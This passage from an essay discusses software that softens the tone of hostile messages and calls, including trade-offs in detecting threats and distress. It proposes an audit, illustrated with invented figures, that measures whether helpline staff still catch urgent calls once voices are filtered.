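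Another proposal is that software should never soften threats or signs of distress, which requires it to recognise them. Suppose an app for separated parents handles 10,000 hostile messages, 100 of which are threats. If its detector recognises 90% of the threats and mistakes 2% of the other messages for threats, the app will soften 10 threats and leave 198 ordinary insults unchanged. The company could make the detector more cautious, so that it recognised 98% of the threats but mistook 10% of the other messages for threats. The app would then soften only 2 threats and still soften 90% of the other messages.

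The cautious setting looks clearly better, because letting an insult through does much less harm than hiding a threat. The choice is harder on a phone line. Fear and pain can sound like anger, so a filter that left every possible sign of distress unchanged might also leave most of the shouting unchanged, and so help operators little. Some threats are also recognizable only to the recipient. "Say hello to your sister for me" could be a courtesy or a threat, and no detector could tell which without information about the family.

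Finally, senders could have the right to opt out. Users of writing assistants already have it, since they choose when to use the tool. If callers could opt out of a voice filter, operators could hear how upset they were. But callers who enjoy frightening operators would presumably opt out too, and staff would lose the protection they were promised. Guerouaou and colleagues suggest that once people can easily control how emotional they sound, others may start blaming them for not doing it. An operator might then hear an unfiltered call as deliberate aggression when the caller was merely desperate.

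A milder version for text avoids most of these problems. A platform that objects to a message could hold it back and let the writer choose between rewording it and not sending it, much as Twitter did with its prompts. The writer then knows what the reader will see. This would be slow in a fast-moving game, where "Hurry up!" is useless after ten seconds, but it would suit an app for separated parents or a company's complaint form. It can't work during a phone call, because the caller has already spoken.

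### Testing a filter on past cases

Most arguments about these rules depend on how many important messages people would miss once the tone has been altered. A company with old recordings could measure this with a fidelity audit, which tests whether staff can still pick out the urgent cases. The method is simple, but nobody seems to have published such an audit.

The company first collects past calls whose outcomes it knows. On a medical helpline, the urgent calls might be those whose callers went into hospital within two days, and at a bank they might be those from customers who lost money because nobody acted in time. The company then runs a copy of each call through the filter at its normal settings. Staff rank the calls by urgency in batches of 20, and nobody hears both versions of the same call. The auditor counts the urgent calls in each batch that staff ranked too low to be reached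 in time.

Evaluations of the filter should count missed cases rather than ask staff whether it affected their judgement, because people who don't notice that tone is influencing them can't say what they would lose without it. Guerouaou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which doctors handling simulated emergency calls gave more urgent responses to patients whose voices software had made more dominant. The doctors attributed their responses to the urgency of the cases, not to the voices.

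Suppose the audit uses 400 calls, 40 of them urgent, and that staff have time to deal with the top five in each batch, or 100 calls in all. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What staff hear | Urgent calls among the 100 dealt with | Urgent calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original voices | 32 | 8 |
| Filtered voices, staff not told | 22 | 18 |
| Filtered voices, staff told and given practice | 25 | 15 |
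| Filtered voices, with a label showing how angry the caller sounded | 30 | 10 |

Staff who know nothing about the filter miss ten more urgent calls than they would without it. With practice they catch three of those ten, which suggests that a small part of the change was a shift and most of it a collapse. With the label they catch eight, so this company could reasonably keep the filter if it also showed the label. If the label made no difference, as with the worry scores in Copenhagen, the company would have to choose between a weaker filter and more missed calls.

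An audit this small would be too imprecise to act on. With 40 urgent calls, the difference between 22 and 25 could easily be chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of urgent calls that staff pick out, the audit would need about 290 urgent calls per version. If a tenth of calls are urgent, that means 2,900 calls per version. At five minutes each, listening to them would take one person about 240 hours, or 30 working days. A large company could afford this, and a small one could ask the filter's supplier to pay for it.

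The audit could also show benefits from the filter. The dominant voices in the emergency experiment drew attention that their cases didn't deserve, which a filter might have prevented. A filter might also have helped the parents with foreign accents on the Danish helpline. The auditor should report results separately for different groups of callers, because a filter that leaves the total unchanged could still help one group at the expense of another.

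A company can't audit the polished messages it receives today because it never had the originals. It could instead take complaints from 2021, before most people had access to a language model, have current assistants polish them, and see whether staff still pick out the customers who later got into serious trouble. This would improve on the tests by Chen and Chen, who had no outcomes to check against. Platform moderators could be tested the same way, using old messages that were followed by a real attack or a long campaign of harassment.

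Past outcomes are an imperfect guide to urgency. If a company rang back quickly and solved the problem, the customer didn't leave, so the call looks routine in the record. An audit based on outcomes would then count the company's good response as evidence that the caller didn't need help. Two or three experienced people could correct much of this by reading the whole file, including the company's response, and judging how urgent the call was, though this would bring back some of the subjectivity that outcomes are meant to avoid.

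A bigger weakness is that staff in an audit are rested and nobody is shouting at them personally. The best argument for filters is that they protect operators from abuse that wears them down until they judge calls badly, and an audit held on a quiet morning would miss that benefit. Some batches should come at the end of a normal shift. If staff then did worse than in the morning with the original voices but about as well with the filtered ones, the company would have evidence that the filter helps tired operators listen.
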